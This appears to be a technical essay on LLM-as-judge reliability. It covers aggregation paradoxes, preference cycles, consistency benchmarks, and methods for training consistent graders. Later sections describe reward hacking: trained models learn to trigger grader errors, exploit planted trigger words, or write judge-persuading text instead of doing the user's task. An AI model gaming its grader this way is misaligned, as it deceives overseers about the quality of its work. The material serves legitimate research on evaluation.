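Three runs of a single LLM judge can produce the same split. If each run passes each criterion with probability 0.7, independently, the split occurs about 13% of the time. Adding runs doesn't fix this, because the judge finds the reply both accurate and safe in only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of runs. Longer lists of criteria make the problem worse. With ten independent criteria that each pass in 90% of runs, each criterion easily gets a majority, but all ten pass in only 35% of runs.

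### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

The developer might hope to fix this by requiring more votes, or fewer. List and Pettit proved that no such rule works in general. Suppose the rule has to meet four conditions:

- it accepts any combination of views, as long as each judge's own views are consistent;
- it counts all judges equally;
- it decides each statement from the votes on that statement alone, in the same way for every statement;
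- its results are consistent and complete, so that it accepts either each statement or its negation.

The rice reply shows the conflict for three judges. Two of them accept "accurate", two accept "safe" and two accept "not both accurate and safe". If two votes are enough to accept a statement, the panel accepts all three statements, which can't all be true. If two votes aren't enough, the panel must reject "accurate" and accept "not accurate", which has one vote. One vote is then enough for any statement, so the panel must also accept "both accurate and safe", which contradicts "not accurate".

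The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives a later version of the result, which drops the requirements to count judges equally and to treat every statement alike. In their place, it requires only that the panel accept whatever all the judges accept. The only rules that meet the conditions are dictatorships, which always copy the views of one particular judge.

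List and Pettit had committees, parties and courts in mind, where ignoring a majority may wrong the people in it. A developer who combines LLM judges wants accurate verdicts and has no duty to give each model a vote, so she can give up whichever condition matters least for accuracy.

### What each way out gives up

| Procedure | Result for the rice reply | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote on the criteria and derive the verdict | Acceptable | The majority's view of the verdict |
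| Vote on the verdict alone | Not acceptable | An agreed reason for the verdict |
| Settle the statements in a fixed order | Depends on the order | The majority's view of a later statement |
| Accept only what all the judges accept | No verdict | A decision on every reply |
| Copy one judge | That judge's verdict | Corrections from the other judges |

Taking a majority vote on each criterion can pass a reply that every judge failed. In List and Pettit's example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will make the sacrifice if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition still passes by two votes to one, so voting on the conditions separately approves it.

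This result can be right, even though it looks absurd. If three judges each misread a different criterion, the majority vote on each criterion corrects all three mistakes. But if at least one of their objections is sound, the same procedure overrules it.

Having judges vote on the overall verdict is stricter than having them vote on each criterion and combining the results. Under an "accurate and safe" standard, a majority that finds a reply both accurate and safe is also a majority for each criterion, so voting on the verdict never passes a reply that voting on the criteria would fail. Suppose each of three judges gets each criterion right 80% of the time, independently. If a reply is accurate and safe, voting on the criteria passes it about 80% of the time and voting on the verdict about 70%. If it is accurate but unsafe, the rates are about 9% and 7%. When the two kinds of reply are equally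 common, voting on the verdict is better only if a wrong pass is at least four times as bad as a wrong fail.

It also leaves the operator unable to tell the writer of the rice reply why the reply failed, because there is no criterion that most of the judges thought it missed.

When a panel settles statements in a fixed order, earlier decisions limit later ones. If the panel settles "safe", then "accurate", then "acceptable", the reply passes. If it still starts with "safe" but settles "acceptable" before "accurate", the reply fails, and the panel has to call it inaccurate although two of the three judges consider it accurate. The order of the last two statements decides the verdict here, so putting safety first doesn't make the policy more cautious. Stored verdicts can also limit later ones. List and Pettit imagine a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence,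 which limits what it can consistently say about other spending in September.

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting gives consistent results if the developer can line the judges up in a single order so that, for every statement, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of judges, the middle judge is then in every majority, so the panel's views are that judge's views and are consistent. Judges who differ only in how lenient they are fit this pattern, but Judges 2 and 3 don't, because each is stricter than the other about something.

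The developer can also publish the share of judges who vote for each criterion and apply a threshold only to the verdict. In the rice example, two-thirds of the judges vote "accurate", two-thirds vote "safe" and one-third vote "both". These shares are coherent, and the contradiction appears only when a program rounds each of them separately. List and Pettit set aside the option of keeping shares because they model a judgment as all or nothing.

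### Cycles among comparisons

Voting can also turn consistent rankings into a preference cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. Suppose three judges rank three replies about rice as follows:

- judge 1: A, B, C
- judge 2: B, C, A
- judge 3: C, A, B

Among three judges, two can prefer A to B, two can prefer B to C, and two can prefer C to A. This resembles the "accurate and safe" case if each comparison is treated as a statement and "better" is required to be transitive. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets a similar list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, for rankings without ties, Arrow's theorem follows from the result about judgments.

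The developer's options are also similar. She can adopt one judge's ranking or return no ranking. She can drop one of the three comparisons, which overrules a majority. Or she can count wins, which here gives a three-way tie even though two of the three judges prefer A to B. Counting wins makes the result for A and B depend on how each did against C.

An LLM judge can produce a cycle without any voting if it uses a different criterion for each pair. For example, it might prefer A to B on safety, B to C on completeness, and C to A on tone.

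### How often judges produce cycles

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced a set of tests called SAGE in December 2025. Each of its 650 questions has six answers, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version.

SAGE has two measures. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs for which swapping the order fails to reverse the result. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change to give a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. The table gives both measures for four of the 13 judges and for 20 graduate students who graded a sample of 50 questions.

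| Judge | Easy: unstable pairs | Easy: changes needed | Hard: unstable pairs | Hard: changes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 1.09 | 25.0% | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 2.16 | 43.6% | 6.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 2.50 | 50.2% | 7.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 3.41 | 57.3% | 8.87 |
| Students | 14.5% | 2.24 | 33.2% | 6.52 |

The second measure reflects cycles less than it seems to, because it mostly counts position bias and random variation a second time. Every unstable pair needs at least one change, so the number of changes is at least 15 times the instability. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard questions, that minimum accounts for 3.75 of the 4.08 changes. For all 13 judges, it accounts for at least 89% of the total.

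The number of changes needed to make a judge's verdicts consistent does set a minimum for its error rate. If the true order of the answers is a ranking with possible ties, correcting all the judge's mistakes would produce a consistent set of verdicts, so the judge must have made at least as many mistakes as there are changes needed. On the hard questions, this minimum is about 14% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts and 30% of Llama's.

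A different student judged each pair in the second order, so the students' figures don't show how often any one person changes a verdict.

SAGE also tested ways to make judges more consistent. When a judge wrote its criteria once for each question and reused them for every pair, instability fell by 16.1% and the number of changes by 11.0%. This supports the idea that the judge's criteria otherwise shift from pair to pair. A panel of three strong models improved on its best member by only 2% and 4% on the hard questions. Debates between copies of one model usually made judgments less consistent. The exception was Qwen3-30B, which improved on the hard questions. However, its starting instability was 0.649 in that test, compared with 0.413 in the main results, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

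Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, counted how often judges' preferences formed a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Four older judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 news articles, three times per pair, on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Each article's eight summaries make 56 groups of three. Depending on the judge and criterion, 0.8–4.1% of these groups formed a cycle, but 33–67% of the articles had at least one.

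Even when cycles are rare, an article with 56 groups has many chances to contain one, so Gupta and Kumar are only partly right that the low average hides unreliable articles. If Llama 3.1 70B's 0.8% rate on coherence applied independently to every group, about 36% of articles would have a cycle, and 33% did. Mistral Small's cycles were more concentrated. Under the same assumption, its 4.1% rate would put a cycle in about 90% of articles, but only half had one. In its worst article, 17 of the 56 groups formed cycles, more than the average of 14 that random choices would produce.

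A count of cycles also misses some errors. If a judge reverses two summaries that are next to each other in its own ranking, no cycle appears, but reversing the best and worst of eight summaries creates six cycles. The count can also miss position bias. A judge that always picked the first summary would produce a ranking with no cycles if the program always listed the summaries in the same order, and Gupta and Kumar do not describe swapping the order.

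### Removing cycles before training

A developer who trains a model on a judge's comparisons has to turn them into numbers. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) describes a method that removes cycles before this step. It reports that when LLM judges compared four replies to one prompt, they produced a cycle in 4.9% of cases on average and 6.7% at most. Four replies contain only four groups of three, so these rates are roughly in line with Gupta and Kumar's.

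The method has four steps:

1. The model in training writes several replies to one prompt, and the judge compares every pair. The program draws an arrow from each winner to the loser, and no arrow for a tie.
2. The program finds the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle, and deletes them. With up to ten replies it can search every possibility. With more, it uses an approximation.
3. Each reply's score is its wins minus its losses among the arrows that remain.
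4. The program subtracts the group's average score, divides by the standard deviation, and passes the result to an ordinary training algorithm.

Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. Every cycle includes D's win over A, so the program deletes that result.

| Reply | Wins minus losses before | After deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | +1 | +2 |
| B | +1 | +1 |
| C | −1 | −1 |
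| D | −1 | −2 |

The deletion separates A from B and C from D, and the other comparisons support it. But in a cycle of three, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, deleting any one arrow breaks the cycle equally well, and the choice of arrow decides which reply comes top. Counting wins would give all three replies the same score, which seems a better summary of what the judge returned.

Liu and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen3-14B with Qwen3-32B as the judge. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, a model trained on plain win rates scored 51.2 and one trained with cycles removed scored 52.7. Breaking cycles at random gave 51.6, and reversing the preferences that caused cycles instead of deleting them gave 51.0. With three other judge prompts, removing cycles gained 0.6 to 1.1 points. When they trained the smaller Qwen3-8B, removing cycles gained 0.5 points over win rates on Arena-Hard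 but scored slightly lower on a writing benchmark.

These gains are small, and each score is the highest that a model reached at any point in two training runs. Using the highest score favours whichever method fluctuates more, and two runs are too few to measure the fluctuations. The advantage over random deletion is also a little puzzling, since the two methods are equally arbitrary on a simple cycle. It would have to come from tangles like the one with A, B, C and D, or from chance.

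Gupta and Kumar tried the same kind of repair and found no overall benefit. They compared each judge's ranking of the eight summarising systems with a human ranking. Repair improved the agreement for one judge, worsened it for another and left two unchanged. Each change was equivalent to reordering one pair of systems, so the test could hardly have detected a modest gain. It also covered only final rankings, while Liu and colleagues used the repaired comparisons as rewards during training.

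Fewer cycles don't imply better verdicts, either. Among the four prompts that Liu and colleagues compared, the more accurate ones produced more cycles. Accuracy ranged from 76.8% to 85.7%, and conflict rates from 2.3% to 6.7%. Ties might explain this, because the program draws no arrow for a tie but counts it as a wrong answer, so a prompt that produced more ties would have a lower accuracy and a lower conflict rate.

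### Recording the conflict

Deleting an arrow also deletes the evidence that the judge was inconsistent. A developer who doesn't need a number for every reply can keep the arrow and report the inconsistency.

Gupta and Kumar replace a judge's single score from 1 to 5 with a set of plausible ratings. On half of their data, they measure how far the judge's scores fall from the human ratings and choose a margin that covers at least 90% of cases. For each new summary, they report every rating within that margin of the judge's score. With a margin of 1, for example, a score of 4 becomes "3, 4 or 5". The sets contained on average about three of the five ratings for relevance, but 4.5 to 5 for consistency and fluency, where they hardly narrow down the rating.

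One proposal is to send a summary to a person when its set of possible scores covers the whole scale. But the margin is the same for every summary a judge grades on a given criterion, so the set's width depends only on the judge's score. Two summaries with a 4 for relevance get equally wide sets even if one is much harder to grade. The method is therefore more useful for finding criteria that a judge can't grade than for finding summaries that need a second look.

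Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, record conflicts separately for each claim. They build on Rumfitt's treatment of denial as an act in its own right. They use one prompt to ask the judge whether it can verify a claim and another to ask whether it can refute it. The claim may be verified only, refuted only, both, or neither. The judge gives a definite verdict in the first two cases and abstains in the others.

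Six models judged 800 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA and SimpleQA, two sets of factual questions. Half of the answers were correct. About 30% of the results were "both" and 11–20% were "neither". The measure of success was macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores for identifying correct answers and incorrect ones.

| Questions and models | One question: macro-F1 | Verify and refute: macro-F1 | Verify and refute: share answered |
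| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA, larger models | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| SimpleQA, larger models | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

The average gain was about 6 points, but the new method took roughly twice the time and text. It also answered only 50–59% of the questions, while the ordinary judge answered all of them, so their scores aren't directly comparable. If the larger models had guessed at random on the GPQA questions they left open, their overall score would be about 0.59 × 0.70 + 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.62 (treating macro-F1 as accuracy), slightly below the ordinary judge's 0.63. The method seems to set doubtful cases aside rather than get more of them right. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary judge that abstained on the same share of questions, for example those on which its repeated verdicts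 were most divided.

Allen and colleagues interpret a result of "both" as a contradiction in the model's knowledge, but it may also reflect a tendency to find whatever the prompt says to look for. In the SimpleQA results, GPT models returned "both" for 59% of claims and "neither" for almost none, while Claude models returned "both" for 20% and "neither" for 30%.

The recorded results can feed into further reasoning. Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic, so that one contradiction doesn't imply everything, and their program treats verification and refutation separately:

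- "not A" is verified if A is refuted, and refuted if A is verified;
- "A and B" is verified if both parts are verified, and refuted if either part is refuted.

Suppose the judge both verifies and refutes "the rice reply is accurate". If it verifies "the rice reply is safe" without refuting it, the combined verdict "accurate and safe" is also both verified and refuted. If it refutes "safe" without verifying it, the combined verdict is only refuted, because the reply fails whether or not it is accurate. Neither result affects the verdict on any other reply.

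The largest demonstration is about drug safety. The program received 28 general rules and 200 facts about drugs. Some of the rules were deliberately false, such as the rule that benzodiazepines aren't addictive. The program derived 712 conclusions and had GPT-4o try to verify and refute each one. It found 92 conflicts, including 25 about opioids that the rules implied were non-addictive and 11 about beta-blockers that they implied were safe for people with asthma. The program could still use the conclusions unaffected by the conflicts.

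The 92 conflicts are between the rules and the judge, not between two verdicts by the judge. The example shows that the program keeps working when its sources disagree. Because the researchers planted the errors, it doesn't show how many errors the program would catch in a real medical database or how many false alarms it would raise. The program can report that its rules imply Valium is non-addictive and that GPT-4o refutes this, but a pharmacist still has to decide whether to remove the rule.

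## Training graders to be consistent, and training models with inconsistent ones

Developers can process a grader's verdicts with votes, thresholds and cycle removal, which leave the grader unchanged. They can also retrain the grader to contradict itself less often. Whether retraining helps depends on what else the training rewards and which errors remain for the next model to learn from.

### Matching responses to instructions

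An early attempt dealt with reward models. In 2023, Shen and colleagues built a benchmark called Contrast Instructions from pairs of instructions that look alike but need different responses. One instruction, for example, asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and its partner asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Call the instructions A and B and their proper responses a and b. The benchmark has two measures:

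response consistency = share of pairs with r(A, a) > r(A, b)

instruction consistency = share of pairs with r(A, a) > r(B, a)

Shen and colleagues trained reward models from LLaMA-7B on data for question answering, translation, summarization and paraphrasing. The table shows the average scores alongside the models' accuracy on ordinary pairs of responses.

| Grader | Response consistency (%) | Instruction consistency (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) |
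| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Standard reward model | 53.6 | 49.4 | 75.6 |
| With both remedies | 57.3 | 54.1 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuned on contrast examples | 64.2 | 62.9 | 76.6 |
| People | 82.8 | 81.7 | not tested |

The human scores come from three of the researchers, who took a majority vote on 100 examples.

The standard model's chance-level instruction consistency is not very surprising. Training on comparisons lets the scores for each prompt shift by their own constant, so it doesn't determine whether r(A, a) should exceed r(B, a). The low response consistency is more worrying because the two responses share a prompt, so this constant can't explain it. The model had probably learned to recognise a good response in general, which doesn't help when both responses are good and only one answers the question.

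One remedy, ConvexDA, changes the training data. It makes five versions of each example by swapping words for synonyms, places them on a plane according to their meaning, and replaces the original with one from the outer edge. The other, RewardFusion, is applied when the model is in use. It finds training responses that are almost the same as the new one and averages their scores with the new response's score, weighting them by similarity. If the new response scores 0.3 and a training response with similarity 0.96 scores 0.1, the fused score is (0.3 + 0.96 × 0.1)/1.96, or about 0.20. Together the remedies added four to five points, but the model remained far behind people.

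Shen and colleagues then trained two chatbots, one with the standard reward model and one with the model fine-tuned on contrast examples. Human raters scored the second chatbot's answers as more useful (57.8% against 50.9%) but hardly more factual (50.0% against 49.1%). The experiment used neither ConvexDA nor RewardFusion, so it doesn't show whether either would have helped. The contrast examples also made the reward model more sensitive to instructions, so the chatbot may have improved because its grader was more accurate rather than more consistent.

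Later work supports the finding that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to a grader's effect in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned some judges to reason before scoring and others to score immediately. After fine-tuning, the two kinds differed only slightly in how much they agreed with a stronger judge, but the models trained with them behaved very differently. Methods for training consistent graders have also changed, and recent ones mostly train LLM judges, rewarding them for keeping the same decision when the prompt changes in a way that shouldn't matter.

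### Rewarding the same decision in both orders

Many of these methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one prompt, a program scores each, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. When ordinary GRPO trains a judge to compare two replies, it treats the two orders of the replies as unrelated prompts, so it never penalises the judge for preferring a different reply when the order is swapped.

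Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, put the two orders into one group. Their method has four steps:

1. Write the comparison in both orders and sample the same number of verdicts from each.
2. Translate every verdict from a position ("the first") into the reply it picks.
3. Give each verdict the reward r = r_acc + r_len + r_fmt + λ·r_con.
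4. Subtract the average reward over both orders, divide by the standard deviation, and train on the result.

Here r_acc is +1 for choosing the correct reply and −1 for choosing the wrong one, while r_len and r_fmt are small bonuses or penalties for length and format. The program pairs each verdict from one order of the replies with a verdict from the other order, and r_con is +1 if both verdicts are for the same reply and −1 if they aren't. The weight λ is normally 1.

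The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on MT-Bench. The last column comes from subtracting one published figure from another.

| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Same verdict in both orders (%) | Right in both (%) | Same verdict but not right (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, no reasoning | 59.6 | 25.2 | 22.2 | 3.0 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 68.7 | 68.2 | 58.0 | 10.2 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 75.7 | 80.6 | 65.4 | 15.2 |
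| Ordinary GRPO plus r_con | 75.2 | 83.1 | 66.5 | 16.6 |
| Full method | 77.6 | 88.0 | 71.7 | 16.3 |

The paper's main comparison is between a trained judge that reasons before judging and an untrained judge that doesn't, so it overstates the effect of training. Letting the untrained judge reason raised its consistency from 25.2% to 68.2%. Training with ordinary GRPO, which doesn't reward consistency, raised it to 80.6%, and the new parts of the method added another 7.4 points. Much of a judge's consistency apparently comes from being right more often, since a judge that is always right can't contradict itself.

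Errors repeated in both orders also became more common. The untrained judge without reasoning made most of its mistakes in only one order, so swapping the order would reveal them. The fully trained judge made fewer mistakes in total, but on about 16% of the pairs it gave the same wrong verdict in both orders, which swapping can't reveal.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues found gains on most of their other benchmarks and with two Qwen3 models, one of similar size and one larger. Their JudgeBench figures need some caution, because the reported accuracy of 57.1% is higher than their other results allow. The trained Llama judge was right in both orders on 32.4% of the JudgeBench pairs and changed its verdict on 41.7%, so its accuracy could be at most 32.4 + 41.7/2, or about 53.3%.

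### When agreement is the only goal

If r_con were the whole reward, a judge could get the maximum reward by calling every reply acceptable without reading it. Its verdict would be the same on every run, in every language and after every paraphrase, and it could avoid contradicting itself by answering "no" whenever someone asks whether a reply is unacceptable.

A correctness term prevents this only if it is weighted heavily enough. Suppose 60% of the replies are acceptable. The judge that passes everything scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for correctness and 1 for consistency, or 0.2 + λ in total. A careful judge that is right on 90% of its runs, independently, scores 0.8 for correctness. Two of its runs agree 82% of the time, so it scores 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 for consistency and 0.8 + 0.64λ in total. When λ is above about 1.67, the judge that passes everything scores higher than the careful one.

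The permutation-aware reward has a milder form of the same problem. Leaving out length and format, a pair of verdicts earns the following on average:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Correctness only | With the consistency reward | At λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 1 | 1 + λ | 2 |
| One right, one wrong | 0 | −λ | −1 |
| Both wrong | −1 | λ − 1 | 0 |

When the reward counts only correctness, a judge scores higher for being right once than for being wrong twice. If λ is greater than one half, it scores higher for being wrong twice. Being right twice still scores highest, so the reward favours consistent mistakes only on pairs that the judge can't work out. When Zheng, Yuan and colleagues raised λ from 0.5 to 2, consistency on MT-Bench rose from 86.4% to 88.6% and accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.5%. These results fit that incentive, although the changes are small and the other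 benchmarks show no clear trend.

ConsJudge, a method from Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judge as A Judge*, has no correctness term. It trains judges for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The judge sees a question, a reference answer and several candidate answers, and picks the best and worst candidates with its reasons. It does this eight times, each time with a different combination of four criteria: freedom from made-up facts, completeness, coherence, and agreement in meaning with the reference. Another model turns each judgment into a vector eᵢ, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program computes

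Sᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ),

the average similarity between judgment i and all k judgments. Training then makes the judgment with the highest score more likely and the one with the lowest score less likely.

The judges became more consistent. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, the average similarity across criteria rose from about 0.75 to 0.90. A question-answering model of the same size averaged 65.7 over six datasets when the trained judge supplied its rewards, compared with 63.6 when the untrained judge did. A smaller model gained less than one point.

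The reference answer seems to have made the judge more accurate. In a test where the judge had to pick the best of several answers, it was correct 52.3% of the time. Training on randomly selected judgments lowered this to 50.5%, while removing the reference answer from the prompt lowered it to 41.1%. On open-ended questions with no reference, selecting the most typical judgment could reinforce a shared mistake. It could also suppress legitimate differences, because the most complete answer is not necessarily the most coherent one. Because the program compares whole texts, two judgments that share most of their wording could also count as similar even if they pick different answers.

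### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Rewarding a judge for picking the right reply also rewards lucky guesses, since a guess between two replies is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges that picked the right reply gave reasons that didn't match those of human experts. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. Such mismatches were rare in mathematics, where few wrong methods lead to the right number.

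In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this comparison into a measure called Rationale Consistency. They split each expert's explanation into separate points, asked the judge for a list of reasons, and had another model match the two lists one to one. The score is the share of the expert's points that the judge also gave.

In one example, a user wants short advertisements for a game called Tips. An expert preferred one reply because the other left out the game's name, broke the character limit and used hashtags, but also noted a fault in the preferred reply. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same reply as the expert. o3 found three of the expert's four points, while o3-mini found none and praised the preferred reply's emoji and its claim to be within the limit. Across the whole test, even the best models found only about 40% of the experts' points.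 The models' other reasons may still be valid, since a judge can notice a real fault that the expert left out.

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of the experts' points that the judge found fell from 25% to 21%, although its verdicts improved. Reasons that praised one reply without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore multiplied two rewards:

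reward = R_reasons × R_verdict.

R_verdict is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. R_reasons is higher when the judge finds more of the expert's points and lists them earlier. If the expert made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match, R_reasons is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If only its fourth and fifth reasons match, R_reasons is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or about 0.16. A correct verdict with no matching reasons gets no reward, whereas Wang, Wang and colleagues give a correct verdict 1 and add a bonus for good reasons.

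With the combined reward, the share of the experts' points that the judge found rose to 37%. A 30-billion-parameter judge trained this way reached 82.0% accuracy on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% after training on verdicts alone. A model trained with this judge also scored higher on creative writing (69.1 against 62.0), but its lead of about two points on difficult general prompts was within the margin of error.

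Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The judge then contradicted itself within a single run, giving verdicts that conflicted with its own reasons. A reward for good reasons, like a reward for agreement, needs to be tied to a correct verdict. The main obstacle to wider use is the cost of having people write the human reasons.

### What reasoning before the verdict adds

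A developer can also get steadier verdicts without any training, by letting the judge reason first. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared three small Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. These are averages for the largest, with 4 billion parameters, over the four parts of the RewardBench test:

| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Computing cost |
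| --- | --- | --- |
| No reasoning | 79.1 | 1 |
| Several runs combined | 80.0 | 3 |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 83.6 | about 8 |
| Written rubric in the prompt | 84.0 | about 1.3 |
| Reasoning | 89.7 | about 1.8 |

Reasoning beat combining several runs by almost ten points, at a lower cost. It also raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same from 83% to 91% when the order of the replies was swapped, and from 74% to 83% when another model padded the worse reply with extra words.

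On safety questions, however, the rubric did better than reasoning, scoring 95.3% against 87.7%, probably because safety grading depends on knowing a particular policy rather than working something out. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on safety and on difficult chat comparisons even with reasoning. All three models are very small by current standards, so the size of the gains may not carry over to larger judges.

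### Random flips in a training signal

Any grader that contradicts itself makes mistakes, and a model in training learns from them. Suppose that the grader's errors are random, so that they depend only on whether an output is good and not on anything else about it. Let FP be the share of bad outputs that it passes and FN the share of good outputs that it fails. A bad output then earns FP on average and a good one earns 1 − FN, and the difference is

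J = 1 − FP − FN.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only the difference in reward between good and bad replies guides the learning. A judge that is right on 80% of its runs, for good and bad replies alike, passes good replies 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. The difference between these rates, J, is 0.6, so a good reply's lead over a bad one is, on average, 60% of what it would be with a judge that was always right.

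*Rate or Fate?* models how training depends on J. When J is above zero, noise mainly slows learning. When J is zero, good and bad outputs receive the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from. Experiments on programming tasks reproduced that boundary. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, add that when J is below zero, the model learns the wrong thing. They report that an LLM judge had an FP of 33.6% and an FN of 16.2% on a set of mathematics problems, which gives a J of about 0.50. A rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of right ones, for a J of about 0.90. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* also describes LLM judges as generally tending to credit wrong answers and rule-based checkers as tending to reject right ones.

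The random errors in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) are independent flips, but the way errors group together also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and deliberately corrupted the results of the tests that graded them. In one version, they sometimes reversed the results for the whole group of answers to a prompt. Reversing 20% of the groups lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, although the margins of error allow larger losses. At 40%, the score dropped sharply.

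The model did worse when grading errors affected answers separately than when they affected whole groups. With 10% of grades reversed, the final score was 0.863 for separate errors and 0.883 for whole-group errors, against 0.884 without noise. The result for separate errors comes from only two training runs, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. Suppose a model writes eight answers and all are wrong. If all eight grades are reversed, the answers still get the same reward as each other, so the model learns nothing from them. If only one is reversed, GRPO treats that answer as a clear winner, about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. At a 10% error rate, separate errors reverse at least one of the eight grades 57% of the time.

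An LLM judge that samples a verdict for each reply makes errors of this separate kind. But its verdicts tend to flip in borderline cases, where a wrong verdict probably does less harm. Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which one model scored 76% on a mathematics test when trained without noise and 72% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

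### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A systematic error depends on some feature of the output, such as a phrase or a format. Suppose a grader passes every reply that names a food-safety agency and judges all other replies correctly. If 5% of replies name an agency and 40% of those give bad advice, the grader is wrong only 2% of the time, and it never contradicts itself. But a model in training can learn that naming an agency always gets a pass. Once every reply names one, the grader passes all the bad advice, and its error rate is 40% or more.

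Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled test by Egashira and colleagues, who planted errors in the grader of an arithmetic task. Without errors, the trained model answered 85.6% of the problems correctly. When the grader passed any answer that contained a certain word, accuracy fell to 0.6%. When the trigger was a certain opening phrase instead, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it gained too little from it. The extra reward a trigger brought, multiplied by how often the model produced it before training, predicted the damage.

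Some systematic errors do little harm because the model can't trigger them. In another study in the survey, incomplete tests passed some wrong programs. This raised the training reward by about eight points but hardly changed results on new problems.

Models also learn to exploit grader errors that nobody planted. In the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, judges that scored without reasoning gave steadily higher rewards as training went on, while the stronger judge's scores for the same model fell. Models trained with reasoning judges scored very well with the stronger judge, but when the researchers read the replies, they found that the models had learned to write text that persuaded judges instead of doing what the user asked. This kind of text also persuaded a different judge, GPT-4.1, in a public benchmark, where a Llama model with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its creative-writing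 comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Judges' tendency to over-credit wrong answers, described in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), is therefore more dangerous when it follows a pattern than when it is random. Making a judge more consistent can make its errors follow a pattern. Majority voting makes a judge's usual verdict more frequent, so if the judge passes a certain kind of bad rice advice on most runs, voting rewards a model in training more reliably for writing it. If the judge usually fails that advice, voting largely removes the reward. Removing the flips improves the training signal only for replies on which the judge's usual verdict is right.

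## Checking that the single verdict is correct

An engineer can't tell from a judge's verdicts alone whether its usual verdict on a reply is correct. If the verdicts conflict, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, they may all be right or all be wrong, and she needs another source to find out which.

### Why agreement proves nothing

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for errors in tasks where nobody can check the answers directly, by testing whether a model's outputs obey a rule that correct answers must obey. For example, rotating a chess position with no pawns and no castling shouldn't change who is winning. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any person, sometimes changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69% after a position was rotated or mirrored. At least one of the two estimates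 must be badly wrong, but the test doesn't show which. Passing the test doesn't show that the estimates are correct, because a program that called every position a draw would always pass.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, describes the same asymmetry for graders. Two graders who disagree can't both be perfect, but two who agree on everything could still have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

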